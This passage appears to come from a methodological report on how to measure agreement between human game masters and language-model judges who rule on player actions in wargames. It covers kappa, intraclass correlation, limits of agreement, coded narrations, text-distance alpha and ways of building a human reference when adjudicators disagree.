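Phi is worth adding when the base rates differ, reported under just one of its five names. AC1 can serve as a check if the researcher committed to it in advance, but it should be reported without the Landis-Koch labels. Researchers should count refusals, ties and unusable outputs separately and state how they handled them. Any interval around these figures has to account for actions that come from the same game.

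It also helps to report how often baselines that don't assess the merits of an action agree with the human adjudicators. The simplest baseline always gives the most common ruling, while others rely on surface features. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, found that predictors using only the surface form of two chatbot answers could reproduce 67.4 per cent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard set of comparisons between chatbot answers. A rule that passes long, confident plans might also agree surprisingly often with some game masters.

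A complete report of the invented example takes only a few lines. Both adjudicators ruled on all 200 actions. The human passed 160 and the model passed 170. They agreed on 170 actions, a rate of 0.85, and kappa was 0.48. A judge that passed every action would have agreed with the human at a rate of 0.80. The model passed 150 of the 160 actions the human passed and failed 20 of the 40 the human failed.

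## Agreement statistics for odds, scores and narrated outcomes

Counting identical answers is a poor measure of agreement on odds, scores or narrated consequences. Two adjudicators can give odds or scores that are close but not identical, and two people almost never write the same sentence when narrating consequences in free text. A comparison therefore has to measure how far apart the rulings are.

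### Odds and the die roll

Suppose a human adjudicator gives the forged pass a 0.60 chance of working and a model gives it 0.45. On a 20-sided die, the pass works on 9 or more under the human's odds and on 12 or more under the model's. If both use the same roll, their outcomes differ only on a 9, 10 or 11, which has a 15 per cent chance. For any two odds *p* and *q*, the outcomes from a shared roll differ with probability |*p* − *q*|.

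If each adjudicator rolls separately, the outcomes differ when the human's roll succeeds and the model's fails, or the reverse:

$$0.60 \times 0.55 + 0.40 \times 0.45 = 0.33 + 0.18 = 0.51$$

Nearly all of that 51 per cent comes from the dice. Two adjudicators who both set the odds at 0.60 and rolled separately would still get different outcomes 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.60 × 0.40). In a test of 100 such actions, a researcher would have to distinguish about 51 disagreements from about 48, when chance typically moves either count by 5.

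It is better to compare the odds before anyone rolls. The gap of 0.15 is then visible on a single action, whereas outcomes decided by a shared roll match 85 per cent of the time. When only outcomes are available, they should at least come from the same roll. The average of |*p* − *q*| over a set of actions is the expected share of outcomes that would differ under shared rolls, so a mean absolute difference of 0.15 means that about one action in seven would turn out differently for the player.

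When adjudicators state a target and a modifier, a researcher has to convert these into odds before comparing them. On a 20-sided die the odds are (21 − target + modifier)/20, kept between 0.05 and 0.95 if a 1 always fails and a 20 always succeeds. In Epstein, a panel of four model judges and the exercise's rulebook gave nearly the same average odds, 0.754 and 0.743. Their average targets were 5.91 and 9.29, which made the panel look far more lenient because it used no modifiers.

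Those averages also hide a good deal of disagreement about individual actions, so odds have to be compared action by action. On the same rolls, the panel changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures.

When a model writes only the result, as in Snow Globe, odds estimated from repeated runs are rough. If the model narrates success 60 per cent of the time, the estimate has a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 runs and 5 percentage points with 100.

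### Why a perfect correlation is not agreement

The next table gives invented odds for eight actions. The generous judge's odds are always 0.2 higher than the human's. The erratic judge's odds also differ from the human's by 0.2 every time, but half are too high and half are too low.

| Action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
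| Generous judge | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Erratic judge | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |

The usual statistics for these odds are:

| | Generous judge | Erratic judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Kendall rank correlation (tau-b) | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency | 1.00 | 0.72 |
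| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference from the human | +0.20 | 0.00 |
| Limits of agreement | +0.20 to +0.20 | −0.42 to +0.42 |
| Mean absolute difference | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Expected successes in eight actions (human: 3.2) | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The generous judge adds 0.2 to the human's odds for every action. Its odds correlate perfectly with the human's, because Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, but they are all wrong if the human's odds are the standard. Players would notice the error because they would succeed 50% more often than under the human.

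Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the order of the odds. All three correlations are equal for yes-or-no rulings, but they differ here. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore treat them as measures of different things when the judge gives continuous scores. Kendall's is the easiest to interpret because it is based on comparing pairs of actions. Of the 28 pairs among the eight actions, the human and the erratic judge put 21 in the same order and five in opposite orders, and the erratic judge ties the other two.

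Rank correlation is useful when the two scales have no common unit, for instance when the human states odds and the model rates plausibility from 1 to 10. It measures whether the model ranks better plans above worse ones, but not whether the model's odds are usable.

Language-model judges can both rank answers poorly and score them too high. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people and two small, older models scored 300 chatbot answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.28 with the average human score and a mean absolute error of 27.7 points, and they were 23.0 points too high on average. For Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation was 0.34, the mean absolute error was 18.6 points, and the average excess was 9.5 points. Subtracting 23 points from every Llama score would remove the average excess but leave the correlation at 0.28.

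Stronger models can also pass a correlation test and fail an agreement test. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 model judges that rated whether an answer matched a reference answer. Of these, 36 passed the first test, a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human rating. Only 27 of those 36 also agreed with the human annotators, as measured by kappa, about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better.

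### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in a set of rulings that comes from real differences between the actions. It has two common forms. Write σ²ₐ for the variance between actions, σ²_b for the variance between the adjudicators' general levels of leniency, and σ²ₑ for everything left over. Then

$$\text{ICC}_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{ICC}_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

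The consistency form leaves out differences in leniency, and the absolute-agreement form counts them as error. For *n* actions and *k* adjudicators, a researcher estimates them as

$$\frac{M_a - M_e}{M_a + (k-1)M_e} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{M_a - M_e}{M_a + (k-1)M_e + \frac{k}{n}(M_b - M_e)}$$

Here *M*ₐ is *k* times the variance of the actions' average odds, *M*_b is *n* times the variance of the adjudicators' average odds, and *M*ₑ is the residual mean square. For the human and the generous judge, the three values are 0.12, 0.16 and 0, so the consistency form is 1 and the absolute-agreement form is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75.

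The erratic judge also has an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.75, so readers can't tell from that figure alone which kind of error a judge makes. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the absolute-agreement and consistency forms. If the two are nearly equal, as they are for the erratic judge, neither adjudicator is systematically more lenient. A consistency figure well above the agreement figure indicates a difference in leniency, in which case both figures are worth reporting.

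*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) measures absolute agreement among human examiners but switches to consistency when comparing four models with the human consensus. It argues that a model that marks every student 0.3 points too low can be corrected by adding a constant to its marks, while a model that ranks the students in the wrong order can't be corrected so easily.

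Ignoring a constant difference between judge and human is reasonable for exam marks, provided someone corrects for it. A constant correction works less well for odds because they cannot exceed 1. A judge that usually gives odds 0.2 higher than a human's cannot do so when the human gives 0.90, so the difference must shrink near the top of the scale, and subtracting 0.2 there would make the judge's odds too low. The correction also has to be estimated from human rulings, and a fair test of the corrected judge needs actions that were not used for that estimate. If the game will use the model's odds uncorrected, the absolute form of the statistic is the relevant one.

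Both forms also depend on which actions the researcher picked. If the human's odds in the example covered a range half as wide and the generous judge still added 0.2 to each, the judge's absolute-agreement ICC would fall from 0.75 to 0.43. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2024), in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*, distinguish how close two observers' ratings are from how well the ratings tell the cases apart. Only the second depends on how varied the cases are. The mean absolute difference measures the first, and stays at 0.20 in the example. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an absolute-agreement ICC together with the mean absolute error divided by the length of the scale, which makes errors on a 5-point and a 100-point scale comparable.

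An ICC can also be calculated for either one rater or the average of several, and the single-rater figure is the relevant one for a game with one umpire. Tiwari's nine annotators had an ICC of 0.996 for their averaged score, which works out to about 0.965 for a single annotator, still very high. The gap is much larger with noisier raters. An ICC of 0.50 for one rater becomes 0.90 for the mean of nine.

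### Limits of agreement

The ICC has no unit, so it can't show how large a typical disagreement is. Limits of agreement do this on the original scale. The statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman introduced them in 1983 for comparing medical instruments, and 85 per cent of the studies covered by the systematic review *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments* use them. The researcher subtracts the human's odds from the model's for each action and calculates

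$$\text{mean difference} \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard deviation of the differences}$$

About 95 per cent of differences should fall between the two limits. For the erratic judge, the limits are −0.42 and +0.42, so an action that the human rates at 0.50 could get odds anywhere from about 0.08 to 0.92 from the model. For the generous judge, both limits are +0.20, so the model consistently rates actions 0.20 higher than the human does.

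The formula assumes that the differences are roughly normal and have the same mean and spread along the whole scale. Odds often violate these assumptions, because estimates near 0 or 1 have little room for error in one direction. A cautious judge might also move every estimate halfway towards 0.50. On the eight actions above, its estimate would be 0.225 too high for the least likely plan and 0.125 too low for the most likely, yet its correlation with the human would be 1 and its mean difference only +0.05.

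A Bland-Altman plot makes such a pattern visible. Each action is a point, with the average of the two rulings on the horizontal axis and their difference on the vertical axis. The cautious judge's points fall on a downward slope. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives a similar case in which one rater scored higher at the low end and lower at the high end. The rank correlation was 0.94, and the problem was not obvious in an ordinary scatterplot. The article advises using a Bland-Altman plot only to describe the data at hand.

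The researcher has to decide in advance how much disagreement is acceptable, as *A Critical Review of Ultra-Short-Term Heart Rate Variability Norms Research* points out, because the limits of agreement don't determine it. For odds, using the same die roll for both sets of odds suggests a way to set the threshold. A designer who could accept a changed outcome on one action in ten could require a mean absolute difference of at most 0.10.

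### Weighted kappa for ordered categories

Some rulings have an order but no natural unit, such as failure, partial success and success. Weighted kappa extends Cohen's kappa to these by counting some disagreements as worse than others:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}$$

*O* is the share of actions that the human puts in category *i* and the model in category *j*, *E* is the share expected if the two ruled independently, and *w* is the penalty. With *c* categories, linear weights are |*i* − *j*|/(*c* − 1), and quadratic weights are the squares of these. On a three-step scale, the penalty for confusing success with partial success is 1/2 under linear weights and 1/4 under quadratic weights. The penalty for confusing success with failure is 1 under both.

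The value of kappa depends on how disagreements are weighted. Vanbelle and colleagues use an example in which two experts classed 33 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal, suspicious or pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one category apart on the other ten. From the published counts, unweighted kappa is 0.55, linear weighted kappa 0.66 and quadratic weighted kappa 0.77. The data don't determine which is right. In a game where partial success is almost as bad for the player as failure, quadratic weights would treat a serious disagreement between the two as a minor one.

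Quadratic weights are standard in automated essay scoring. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) found quadratic weighted kappa to be the most common measure in the studies it collected and preferred it to correlations, which measure association and can be high when agreement is low. But like the absolute-agreement ICC, quadratic weighted kappa can give a generous judge and an erratic one the same value. For the eight actions above, it is 0.72 for both.

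*Exposía* (2026), a study of academic-writing assessment, reports quadratic weighted agreement without a chance correction, on the grounds that kappa and alpha can mislead when most scores are alike. On a three-point scale, a judge that answered "partial success" to everything would score at least 0.75 on this measure, because it would never be more than one step from the human, but its weighted kappa would be 0. *Exposía* also reports alpha, the correlation and the mean difference, which together would reveal such a judge.

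### Coding a narration into fields

Narrated outcomes have no scale for measuring agreement. Suppose the human writes, "The guard waves her through, then copies the pass number into his log." The model writes, "The guard shrugs and lets her in, but she drops her lock picks on the stairs." The guard lets her in either way, but the two games would continue differently.

One approach is to decide beforehand which consequences matter and have a coder extract them from each narration.

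| Field | Human's narration | Model's narration |
|---|---|---|
| Is she inside? | Yes | Yes |
| What has the guard learned? | The pass number | Nothing |
| What has she lost? | Nothing | Her lock picks |
| Who is hurt? | Nobody | Nobody |

Each field then gets a statistic that suits it. Kappa works for a yes-or-no field, such as whether a character is inside, and the mean absolute difference works for a count, such as soldiers lost. The fields are best kept separate, since pooling them causes the same problems as pooling yes-or-no decisions.

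*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) describes a way to compare fields that hold lists of varying length. The method averages the distance from each entry in one list to the closest entry in the other, does the same in the opposite direction, and takes the mean of the two averages. If the human lists a log entry and the model lists the same log entry plus an alarm at distance 1 from it, the average is 0 from the human's list to the model's and 1/2 in the other direction, so the overall distance is 0.25. A one-way comparison from the human's list would miss the alarm. The method needs a special rule for empty lists, which have no entries to average.

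Coding the narrations adds another human judgement. The model's narration doesn't mention a log, so a coder could record either "nothing learned" or "not stated". These are different claims about the game world, and the instructions should specify which to use. At least two people should code a sample of the narrations independently, without knowing who wrote them, because otherwise a coder's misreading looks like a disagreement between adjudicators. Coding also misses anything the form has no field for. For example, if only the model had the guard fall in love with the spy, a form without a field for that would not record the difference.

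In software with grounded variables, such as Concordia, a researcher can compare the changes to those variables directly and leave only the remaining consequences to coders.

### Distance between texts

Krippendorff's alpha, which the last section applied to categories, also works with any measure of distance between two rulings:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{mean distance between rulings on the same action}}{\text{mean distance between rulings on different actions}}$$

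Alpha's denominator is the average distance between narrations of different actions, which serves as the distance expected by chance. If narrations of the same action are 0.3 apart on average and narrations of different actions are 0.6 apart, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The method doesn't require anyone to define fields, and it can handle thousands of narrations.

Alpha depends heavily on the distance used. Braylan and colleagues calculated it for 2,490 English translations of 250 Japanese sentences, using four distances. Levenshtein distance counts the words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one translation into another. BLEU and its variant GLEU measure overlap in short sequences of words. BERTScore matches words using the vectors a language model assigns them in context.

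| Distance | Alpha | Sigma |
|---|---|---|
| Levenshtein | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| GLEU | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 |

Alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45 for the same translations, depending on how the distance between them is measured. All four values are far below 0.667, which Krippendorff called the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable data, although he did not have translations in mind. Alpha is also higher with plain word edits than with BLEU or GLEU, which researchers designed for judging translations.

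Braylan and colleagues trace the problem to the use of averages. Good translations of one sentence can be fairly far apart and still be much closer to one another than to translations of other sentences. Their alternative, sigma, is the share of same-item distances for which fewer than 5 per cent of different-item distances are smaller. In two invented datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33, sigma is 0.26 where the two sets of distances overlap heavily and 0.98 where they barely overlap. To choose a distance measure, they use a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares the full distributions of same-item and different-item distances, and prefer the measure that separates them best. On the translations, the test ranks BERTScore first and Levenshtein last, as they expected.

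This baseline is too easy to beat for refereeing. Two narrations of the forged pass will both mention a guard, a pass and a door, while a narration of a naval battle will mention none of them. The first two will therefore look similar even if the spy gets past the guard in one and goes to prison in the other. Alpha and sigma would mostly measure whether the adjudicators described the same scene. A harder baseline would compare each narration with one that describes the same action but deliberately reverses the result.

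A small test shows the difficulty by comparing "the guard sees you" with one sentence that reverses the result and one that keeps it. The last column gives one minus the cosine of the angle between the word-count vectors of the two sentences being compared.

| Compared with "the guard sees you" | Same result? | Word edits | Word-count distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the guard does not see you" | No | 3 | 0.39 |
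| "you are spotted by the sentry" | Yes | 6 | 0.59 |

Both distances put the contradiction closer than the paraphrase. Text embeddings replace the word counts with vectors learned by a language model, and they should do better on the paraphrase because "guard" and "sentry" appear in similar contexts. They may still put "sees" too close to "does not see", and results can vary between embedding models. Before using a model, a researcher should test it on these three sentences and a few dozen like them from the actual game. If contradictions often come out closer than paraphrases, the distance is unsuitable for comparing outcomes. Long narrations are harder than these short sentences, because a single "not" has much less weight among 200 words.

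### Blind readers

People can also compare the narrations directly. A reader sees the player's action and two narrations in random order, without knowing who wrote them, and says whether they describe the same, partly the same or different results. Readers handle negation, paraphrase and unexpected consequences better than the other methods do, but they cost much more per pair.

In *Judge's Verdict*, a close parallel, three trained annotators judged whether each of 1,994 answers matched a reference answer fully, partly or not at all. The average kappa between annotators was 0.80, so people can make this kind of comparison fairly consistently. However, the annotators had advantages that readers of narrations may lack. The questions had factual answers, and the annotators had to reach 80 per cent accuracy in a 350-task pilot before the main work began.

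In a game, a practical definition of "the same result" is that the next player would have the same options and information. By this definition, a guard who shrugs is equivalent to one who smiles, but not to one who writes down the pass number. The test should also include pairs in which people wrote both narrations, since two human game masters may describe different but acceptable results. Some pairs should have plainly opposite results, to check that readers are paying attention. If readers call 60 per cent of human-model pairs the same, that is a poor result when the rate for human-human pairs is 90 per cent, but a good one when it is 62 per cent.

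A language model could do the reading more cheaply, but its readings would also have to be compared with those of human readers. The standard scoring tool in *Judge's Verdict* runs a model twice, with the two texts in opposite orders, and averages the answers. The same precaution makes sense for narrations.

### Matching the statistic to the ruling

| Kind of ruling | Suitable statistic | Main weakness |
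|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, or unordered categories | Table of counts with Cohen's kappa | Kappa falls when one ruling dominates |
| Ordered categories, such as partial success | Weighted kappa with stated weights | The value depends on the weights |
| Odds | Mean absolute difference, with the mean difference | Neither shows where on the scale the errors occur |
| Outcomes without stated odds | Share changed on a shared roll | Most rolls hide a moderate gap in odds |
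| Scores on a common scale | Both forms of the ICC, with limits of agreement | The ICC depends on the spread of cases, and the limits assume even errors along the scale |
| Scores on different scales | Rank correlation | A constant error has no effect on it |
| Consequences known in advance | A separate statistic for each coded field | Anything outside the fields goes uncounted |
| Large sets of free narrations | Distance-based alpha or sigma, after a negation test | Opposite results in similar words can look close |
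| Small sets of free narrations | Share of pairs that blind readers call the same | High cost, and dependence on the definition of "same" |

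## The comparison standard when human adjudicators disagree

The statistics in the last two sections compare a model with "the human", but a study may well have several human adjudicators who rule differently on the same action. The researcher then has to turn their rulings into a human reference before calculating the statistics, and the method used can determine which of two model judges looks better.

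### One expert, a majority, a consensus or the full spread

The comparison standard can be one expert's rulings, the majority ruling of a panel, a consensus the panel reaches by discussion, or the full spread of the panel's rulings, such as 60 per cent success and 40 per cent failure.

Suppose players attempt 100 bluffs similar to the forged pass, without rolling dice, and 60 per cent of game masters would rule each one a success. A steady judge rules all 100 successful, while a mixed judge rules 60 of them successful, chosen at random.

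| Human reference | Steady judge | Mixed judge |
|---|---|---|
| One game master | 60% agreement | 52% agreement |
| Majority of a large panel | 100% agreement | 60% agreement |
| Consensus, if the panel always settles on success | 100% agreement | 60% agreement |
| Consensus, if a doubter always persuades the rest | 0% agreement | 40% agreement |
| Full spread | Passes 40 points too many | Same share as the humans |

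A designer who wants predictable rulings would probably choose the steady judge. The mixed judge is better for a researcher who wants to know how the same scenario would go at many different tables, because the steady judge would never rule that the guard catches the spy.

A consensus can differ from a majority because discussion brings out facts. If only one game master remembers that the garrison changed the colour of its passes last week, the others would outvote her, but after a discussion they would probably all agree that the player's bluff fails. A group can also defer to its most senior member during discussion. In both cases the record won't show the disagreement unless the researcher collects individual rulings before the discussion.

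Using the full spread of human rulings as the reference requires the most data. Each action needs several human rulings and several runs of the model, because a judge could match the overall human pass rate of 60 per cent while passing the wrong actions.

### Why a majority is easier to match than a person

Suppose each action can receive one of two rulings, and every adjudicator independently gives the more common one 80 per cent of the time. If the model does the same, it agrees with any one person on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of actions, the same rate at which two people agree with each other.

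The majority of a three-member panel gives the common ruling 90 per cent of the time, because it goes the other way only when at least two members do. The model agrees with that majority on 74 per cent of actions, and with the majority of a nine-member panel on 79 per cent. The model is the same in both comparisons, and agreement rises because the larger panel's majority has much less random variation.

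Comparing the model's 74 per cent with the humans' 68 per cent would wrongly suggest that the model outperforms them. Scoring each person against a majority that includes that person's own vote creates the opposite error. In a panel of three, each human then scores 84 per cent, and the model looks worse even though it is as typical as they are.

### Forced choice and response sets

A game master often thinks the bluff could reasonably go either way and announces one result because the game needs one. Even the full spread of rulings doesn't show this, because it treats each adjudicator as having a single ruling in mind. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for rating indeterminacy, in which one rater may consider several ratings correct for the same item.

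They attribute the disagreement to ambiguity, where context is missing, and vagueness, where the definition of the rated property is incomplete. The forged pass has both problems. The player didn't say how good the forgery is, and the rules may not specify whether the bluff succeeds if the guard lets her in but remembers her face.

Under forced choice, a rater picks one answer, whereas a response set contains every answer the rater considers reasonable. For a success-or-failure ruling, the possible response sets are success only, failure only, and either.

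Suppose 40 per cent of adjudicators accept only success, 20 per cent accept only failure, and 40 per cent accept either, and that a model's repeated runs split in the same proportions. When adjudicators who accept either must choose, they rule success 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because they like to keep the story moving. The model's runs that accept either rule success 20 per cent of the time. Success therefore gets 40 + 32 = 72 per cent of the human rulings but 40 + 8 = 48 per cent of the model's. Most adjudicators rule success and most of the model's runs rule failure, even though the same proportion of each accepts each outcome.

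A second model can show the reverse. It never accepts both results, and its beliefs happen to split 72 to 28.

| | Humans | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only success | 40% | 40% | 72% |
| Accept only failure | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| Accept either | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Rule success under forced choice | 72% | 48% | 72% |
| Consider success reasonable | 80% | 80% | 72% |
| Consider failure reasonable | 60% | 60% | 28% |

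With forced choices, the second model agrees with a randomly chosen human 60 per cent of the time, exactly as often as two humans agree with each other. The first model agrees 49 per cent of the time. On this measure, a researcher would pick the second model, even though it is the one whose beliefs differ from the humans'.

Guerdan and colleagues write the process as a chain of three parts, belief, error and forced choice:

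$$\mathbf{O} = \mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{E}\,\boldsymbol{\theta}^*$$

Here **θ*** is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they made no mistakes, **E** describes how often a mistake turns one response set into another, and **F** gives the probability of each forced choice for each response set. **O** is the distribution of answers that the researcher sees. Without errors, the human column works out as

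$$\begin{pmatrix}0.72\\0.28\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0.8\\0&1&0.2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4\\0.2\\0.4\end{pmatrix}$$

If a tenth of the people who accept only failure overlook the word "forged" and report only success, the response sets become 42, 18 and 40 per cent, and forced choice shows 74 per cent success. That figure alone does not show how much is due to belief, to carelessness and to a habit of favouring the player.

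Researchers have proved that one can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task is fully specified, meaning it offers a separate answer for each possible response set. Otherwise, infinitely many distributions of belief fit the same rulings, so collecting more forced choices from more people doesn't help.

Their preferred measure takes the difference between how often humans and the model include each answer in their response sets, sums the squared differences for each item, and averages the sums over all items. For the forged pass, the first model's error is 0 and the second's is 0.08² + 0.32² ≈ 0.11.

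The user then sets a threshold for cases that could go either way. A game meant to expose flaws in a real plan might count an action as failed if at least half of adjudicators consider failure reasonable. By that rule, the bluff fails under the humans (60 per cent) and the first model (60 per cent) but not under the second (28 per cent). A more generous designer could pass any action for which at least half consider success reasonable, and the bluff would then pass under all three.

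### Testing the framework on toxicity and other ratings

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 existing rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31 per cent worse than judges selected with response sets. Performance was measured either by how closely a judge matched human raters' decisions about which texts to filter out, or by how accurately it estimated how common a property such as toxicity was.

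The toxicity task used online comments that people had rated as very toxic, toxic, or not toxic or unsure. Each model rated the comments repeatedly under two prompts, one asking for the single best option and the other for every option that could reasonably apply. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by choosing mostly comments on which the original raters had disagreed.

The human data contained only forced choices. To get human response sets, the researchers assumed that some fraction of the people who had answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and repeated the analysis for a range of fractions. They took that range from the models, whose response sets they could observe. In an early version of the paper, with fewer models, the judge that ranked first on toxicity under forced choice was not the one that best matched the human filtering decisions. The same problem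 appears in Guerdan's code repository for the paper, where OpenAI's o3-mini is the best judge in the example but ranks only fourth under forced choice.

The experiments show that models differ widely in how they resolve indeterminacy and that this can change a ranking. The experiments don't establish how people resolve it, because nobody asked the original raters for response sets. The 31 per cent loss is the largest in the experiments, so the loss in a typical study would be smaller.

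The framework has not yet been tested on game rulings, but applying it should take little extra effort for decisions with few possible answers. A form with the options "success only", "failure only" and "either is reasonable" fully specifies the task. Cautious adjudicators might tick "either" every time, but according to the repository, forcing a choice only hides the uncertainty. The repository also notes that response sets may save effort on yes-or-no questions, though they could slow raters down when there are many options.

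For a study that already has forced choices, the repository suggests collecting about 100 paired ratings, in which people give both a forced choice and a response set, to estimate **F**. If that isn't possible, the researcher can check whether the ranking of judges stays the same under different assumptions about **F**.

The framework covers only answers from a fixed list, so it does not apply to odds. A rough equivalent would be to ask each adjudicator for the lowest and highest odds they would accept. If a game master would accept anything from 0.40 to 0.65 for the forged pass, a model's estimate of 0.45 would not count as disagreement, even if her own figure was 0.60.

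### Could the model take one person's place?

Some tests avoid choosing a single reference by checking whether the model could replace a panel member. The simplest is a leave-one-out comparison. With adjudicators A, B and C, the researcher sets A aside and scores both A and the model against B and C, then does the same for B and for C. In the earlier example of equally typical adjudicators, the model and the humans all score 68 per cent, as they should.

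*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon et al., 2025) presents a statistical procedure for deciding whether a model can replace human adjudicators. The researcher excludes each adjudicator in turn and checks, for each action, whether the model or the excluded person is closer to the remaining adjudicators. The closer one gets a point, and both get a point if they tie. The model passes against that person if the share of actions on which it gets a point is reliably higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much quality the researcher would give up for a cheaper and faster judge. The model passes overall if it passes against at least half of the adjudicators.

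Suppose that over 100 actions the model is closer to B and C on 12, A is closer on 18, and they tie on 70. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.82 and A's is 0.88. With a margin of 0.1, the model passes if its share is reliably above 0.78, which is A's share minus the margin. It is 0.04 above that, but the standard error is 0.05, so the model fails. At the same rates, it would need about 500 actions to pass. With a margin of 0.2, it passes easily on the original 100. "The model can replace a human" therefore means only that the model is not worse by more than the margin, so readers need to know what the margin is.

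Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, all now well out of date, and some models passed some of the time. Closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones, and results varied with the prompt.

The test needs the same people to rate every item, which is rare in wargaming because different umpires run different games. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and a few human ratings for each, then replaces one of those ratings with the model's. The model passes if agreement within the mixed panels is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panels. About 100 items are often enough. Models passed in roughly half of the set-ups, and the result depended mainly on the task. The method still needs more than one human ruling per action, so a game with a single umpire can't supply the data.

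*Judge's Verdict*, whose blind comparison of answers the last section described, uses a z-score:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

To calculate *z*, Han and colleagues take the model's average kappa with the three annotators, subtract the mean of the three kappas between pairs of annotators, and divide by the standard deviation of those three kappas. They call a judge "human-like" if *z* is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. Of the 27 judges that passed, 23 were human-like and four were super-consistent.

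The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, which makes the test erratic. If the human pairs have kappas of 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81, a judge with 0.78 gets a *z* of −2.4 and fails. If they have 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00, a judge with 0.65 gets −0.9 and passes. More items would make each kappa more precise but wouldn't fix this, because the deviation measures how much the pairs differ. The labels are also sensitive to the cut-off, and raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes all four super-consistent judges human-like.

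The published *z* scores also don't follow from the formula as printed. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, so its *z* should be negative, but it is listed as +0.41. Han and colleagues mention that the human average varies with the model in the group, so they evidently used a different mean for these scores. The kappas are easier to interpret than the *z* scores.

### Agreeing with experts more than they agree with each other

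A model judge can agree with human experts more closely than the experts agree with one another. Han and colleagues found an average kappa of 0.813 between Mixtral 8x22B and their expert annotators, compared with 0.801 between pairs of annotators.

A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just by predicting the most common verdict, so this result does not show that the judge is better than the experts. Suppose each verdict has two possible answers and experts split 70 to 30 on every item. Two experts then agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. A judge that always gives the more common verdict agrees with an expert 70 per cent of the time, and no judge could do better when experts agree with each other 58 per cent of the time.

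A judge could score lower on this measure by being right where most experts are wrong. If it detected a flaw that most experts had missed in one item out of five, and gave the minority's verdict on those items, its agreement would fall from 70 to 62 per cent. High agreement can also come from a bias that the judge shares with the experts, such as a preference for polished writing.

The ranking in *Judge's Verdict* is another reason for caution. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from 2024, had the highest correlation with the average human rating, at 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-5 chat model, more than a year newer, came 33rd with 0.81. The older model seems unlikely to be better at checking facts. The newer one may apply the instructions more strictly than the annotators did, or give partial credit differently. Han and colleagues say that super-consistency could reflect either greater reliability or an oversimplified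 view of complex cases.

Showing that one expert judges better than another requires evidence beyond their verdicts, such as whether a reported result replicates. Adjudicators of imaginary events seldom have such evidence, except on questions that the rulebook or the game's records can settle.

### Is human disagreement noise or legitimate difference?

Using the majority verdict as the reference makes most sense if human disagreement is noise, meaning that there is one right answer and adjudicators sometimes miss it through haste, fatigue or bias. A vote then removes much of the error.

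*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites human agreement of only 66 and 63 per cent in two well-known sets of chatbot comparisons. It also reports a test in which people saw the same two answers in both orders. On complex tasks, they did not give the same preference both times for about a third of the pairs. People who contradict themselves that often will also disagree with others, whatever their considered views are. Comparing such answers is demanding. In a timing study with 20 researchers, one comparison between similar answers took 10.4 minutes on average.

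Feng and colleagues conclude that human annotation may not be a reliable gold standard, and they propose testing model judges for consistency without any human reference. This would detect a judge whose rulings on the same action vary, but not one that consistently rejects every bluff.

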